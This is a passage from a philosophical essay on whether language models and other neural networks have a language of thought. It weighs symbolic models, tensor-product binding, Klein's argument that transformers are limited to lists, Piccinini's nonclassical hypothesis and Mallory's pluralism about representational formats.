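Quilty-Dunn and colleagues claim only that symbolic models are still useful and sometimes fit human behavior better than deep networks do. They don't predict that networks will fail to match human performance, which would be risky because networks can approximate practically any function. In one experiment they cite, people had to spot the odd shape in a group. French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults without formal education all behaved more like a model that lists discrete geometric properties than like the neural networks tested.

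It would count against this argument if a network without built-in symbols matched human behavior better than symbolic models do. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports four experiments on learning logical rules, a kind of task Quilty-Dunn and colleagues had relied on. Language models matched human learning more closely than symbolic models with built-in logical concepts did. The paper suggests that some language models have a language of thought, if having logical concepts is part of what that requires. It also suggests that they may not simply implement existing theories, since they match people better than those theories do.

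That result weakens the case for symbolic models of rule learning, but it doesn't settle what format the representations take. A language model is trained on a great deal of human reasoning and could reproduce the human pattern of guesses through many different internal mechanisms. The result also doesn't address the evidence from object files.

The tensor products are more awkward for Quilty-Dunn and colleagues. Millière reads them as holding that a network can match human performance only by implementing core features of a language of thought. But they also deny that tensor products have role-filler independence, one of those features. If GPT-OSS handles grammar and code with states close to tensor products, it seems to do a good deal of structured processing without the kind of constituents they require. They could relax that requirement or argue that the tasks were too easy to provide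 much evidence.

McCoy and colleagues found that networks developed symbolic structure even though nobody had designed them to use symbols, so they reject the eliminativist view that the success of neural networks allows theories of thought to do without symbols. The structure they found is only approximate, so they also reject the implementationalist view that a successful network must contain a symbol system. They prefer what Smolensky called limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit but never quite become them.

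As evidence, they cite the roughly one in ten edits that failed and the better reconstruction of sentences from the formula's vectors. They add that the deviations may help a network combine strict rules with looser statistical knowledge.

This evidence is less decisive than it sounds, because an edit can fail when the researchers chose the wrong roles, even if the network's own symbols are exact. An approximate state can also implement an exact symbol. If a memory chip stores a 1 as 5 volts and one cell drifts to 4.8, the chip still stores a 1, because the next circuit treats any high voltage alike and restores it to 5. The same could be true of a network if its later layers don't respond to the deviations. Researchers could test this by pushing a state slightly away from the formula's value and seeing whether the answer shifts a little or stays the same.

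Limitivism is also hard to refute as it stands, because any imperfect fit counts in its favour. McCoy and colleagues leave open whether networks approach the limit with more training, larger size, less noise or something else. If larger networks performed better but followed the formula less closely, that would count against the version based on network size.

### Binding by degrees

Millière agrees that networks have parts that combine, but he calls their binding "fuzzy". A conventional program stores the value of a variable in a memory slot. Writing to one slot doesn't change the others, and reading a slot returns exactly what the program put there. A network stores values in subspaces, or groups of directions, which can overlap. When the roles of chaser and chased overlapped in the earlier example, reading out the chaser gave mostly cats with some dogs mixed in. Millière considers role-filler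 independence in such a network a matter of degree.

One mechanism he has in mind is the induction head, an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If a story has introduced a character called Zoe Blix, the head makes "Blix" more likely after the next "Zoe". It can do this for names that never appeared in training, so it follows something like a general rule, but it does so through overlapping subspaces rather than separate slots.

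Millière concludes that networks have real but non-classical structure, and that calling it a language of thought would trivialise the term. The hypothesis excludes very little if it requires only that thoughts have parts that combine. Requiring discrete symbols bound to variables makes it a substantial claim, but the evidence suggests that networks don't meet that requirement.

A network could also fall between these options. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' six properties require much more than parts that combine, and a network with fuzzy binding would partly have one of them. Human binding is imperfect too, which would fit Millière's view that human thought and neural networks may both lie somewhere between unstructured association and perfect systematicity.

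Millière's description of networks could turn out to be wrong. Suppose a model reads a list of who owns each of 20 objects. If its binding is fuzzy, it should confuse owners more often as the list grows or as their roles become more alike, and replacing one owner in its internal state should slightly disturb the others. If neither happened, the subspaces would function as memory slots, and Millière would lose his main reason for calling them non-classical.

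### Are transformers limited to lists?

The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What Do Language Models Model?* (2025) that transformers lack the kind of format human language requires. He sorts formats by how much order they have. A set has none, a list has a single order, and a tree or a network of links has more structure than a list. He thinks cognitive science has shown that people need more than lists to process language, because words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases.

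He doesn't examine what trained models represent. Instead, he asks what a transformer's basic operations leave unchanged. In simplified form, attention computes a weighted sum for each position i:

output at i = Σⱼ w(xᵢ, xⱼ) v(xⱼ)

The weight w depends only on the two vectors, and v is the information that position j contributes. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the words of "cats eat fish" only shuffles the outputs. Klein compares the network's internal state to a bag of Scrabble tiles. Transformers can use word order only because developers add position information to each vector, like writing a number on every tile.

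Models that generate text are further restricted because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Klein gives the examples "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, and only the later words settle which. The vectors at "fish" are the same in both sentences, and the model can't go back and change them. Klein infers that the format is at most a list, because the model can't attach later words to a structure it has already built.

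Klein concedes that the argument isn't conclusive. The vector at a later position could encode the structure of the whole sentence so far, so that the one at "giant" includes the fact that "fish" was a noun. He sees no obvious mechanism for this, because every position would need room for arbitrarily complex structures. He has archived the paper as a draft he is "not entirely happy with", although he stands by the general argument.

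GPT-OSS seems to do much of what Klein considers unlikely, since its vectors for later tokens also represent earlier words and their grammatical roles. Unlike the models Klein discusses, it adjusts the comparison between two tokens according to their positions, so w depends on i and j as well as on the vectors, and the attention step takes order into account. Later tokens still cannot change the vectors at earlier positions.

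Klein could answer that a network can represent a tree without using a tree as its format. A photograph of a family tree shows who everyone's parents are, but it doesn't provide an operation for finding a parent. A role such as "adjective that modifies the object" could likewise be one label in a long flat list. A component that moves from any phrase to the larger phrase containing it, at any depth of nesting, would be good evidence against him. If a model needed a separately learned label for each depth and failed just beyond the depths in its training data, that would support him. Failure on deeply nested sentences would not be enough by itself, since people have trouble with those too.

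One could also accept Klein's claim about transformers and argue that if they handle language this well with lists, perhaps people use lists too. Klein rejects this because he thinks the evidence about people is extensive, and because brains have to save energy, which makes an efficient format valuable.

### Language-like representation without classical computation

Much of the argument about implementation assumes that language-like representations come with a classical machine that processes them. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, separates the two. He is concerned with brains rather than language models, but his distinctions apply to both:

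| Version of the hypothesis | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Representational | Some inner states represent in a language-like way |
| Computational | In addition, the system processes these states by computation |
| Classical | In addition, the representations and computations are digital |
| Nonclassical | The system computes with language-like states, but not digitally |

Piccinini uses "digit" to mean a discrete state that belongs to one of finitely many types. The system must be able to tell these types apart reliably and string digits together in a definite order. A system can sort things into categories without having digits. For example, an animal can respond to a continuous range of colours as if it had a sharp boundary, even though the animal's neural states vary by degrees.

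Fodor had a good reason to want digital symbols, because they explain how a machine can draw valid conclusions by reacting only to the form of its sentences. Piccinini argues that neuroscience rules out such symbols in brains and supports a nonclassical language of thought, in which computation depends on syntax and many other features. Language models reason better when the conclusion is believable, and this content effect would fit such a system.

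A language of thought is classical in Piccinini's sense only if it has digital symbols at the level of inner words and basic operations that apply to those symbols. Running on digital chips doesn't make language models classical in this sense, because the chips' digits encode the numbers in the models' vectors, and no digit is an inner word for cats.

*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) draws a similar distinction between representation and inference. Even if a model's representations had the full structure of propositions, the model would not think by inference unless the steps between them happened because of that structure. Suppose that a model represents "the key is in the desk or the drawer" and "the key is not in the desk" with their full structure. If it answers "drawer" only because keys and drawers often occur together in text, it is not using that structure. Researchers could test for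 this by changing the "or" to "and" inside the model's state. The two premises would then contradict each other, and a model that reasons from their structure should no longer treat "drawer" as an ordinary conclusion.

The paper casts doubt on whether models have such representations at all, partly because earlier evidence suggested that transformers don't use variable binding. The edits to GPT-OSS now count against that doubt, but the requirement about inference still has to be met. If edits to language-like parts changed what a model reported but never what it inferred, the model would fit only the representational version of the hypothesis. If its inferences depended on form alone and it treated its inner words as exact types, the nonclassical version would be wrong about that model.

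### Several formats, or a format of its own

Klein asks what format a transformer's internal state has. Mallory expects a transformer to combine several formats. Some of a model's representations are purely nominal, meaning that the relations between them stand for nothing. For example, the numbers that identify tokens can be arbitrary, with "cat" next to "parliament" in the list for no reason. Other representations have an analogue structure that mirrors something in the world. Directions in the embedding space carry some contents, and distances carry others. Mallory also distinguishes what a model stores permanently in its weights from what its vectors represent while it processes a particular text.

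If Mallory is right, "Does the network have a language of thought?" is too coarse a question, and we need to ask which vehicles later layers use for a given task, and how. Pluralism risks becoming unfalsifiable if its defenders can explain every puzzling result by adding another format. But it can still be tested, because it would fail if one scheme covered all the cases. McCoy and colleagues note that tensor products can take continuous fillers as well as discrete ones, so the same binding scheme could handle a noun in one role and a position on the weekday circle in another. A model that worked this way throughout would have one scheme with varied contents, and its formats would be less separate than Mallory suggests.

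Vectors might also be a format in their own right, distinct from both sentences and pictures. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues include vectors in similarity spaces among the possible alternatives to a language of thought. A network can add vectors, scale them, or compare them by angle, operations that sentences don't allow.

Suppose a network fills the role of chaser with 0.7 times the vector for cats plus 0.3 times the vector for dogs. No ordinary sentence has a subject like that. "Cats or dogs" doesn't favour either, and "probably cats" adds a claim about probability. A picture of something between a cat and a dog would depict a hybrid animal. If later layers used the proportions, for instance to make "miaow" a correspondingly likelier continuation than "bark", the network would be using a representation with no close counterpart in sentences or pictures.

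The obvious objection is that a vector is a medium, like ink. Ink can form a sentence or a drawing, and a list of numbers can encode the letters of a word or the pixels of a photograph. Mallory makes a related distinction between the ways a medium can vary and the variations a system's operations are sensitive to. Vectors are a format of their own only where the network's operations depend on their distinctive properties, such as proportions and angles.

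The answer seems to depend on what the network is representing. When Claude settled on one of two blended countries, its vectors behaved as if they carried separate symbols. But Llama's answer when it adds six months to August depends on angles, which neither a sentence nor a picture would supply in that form.
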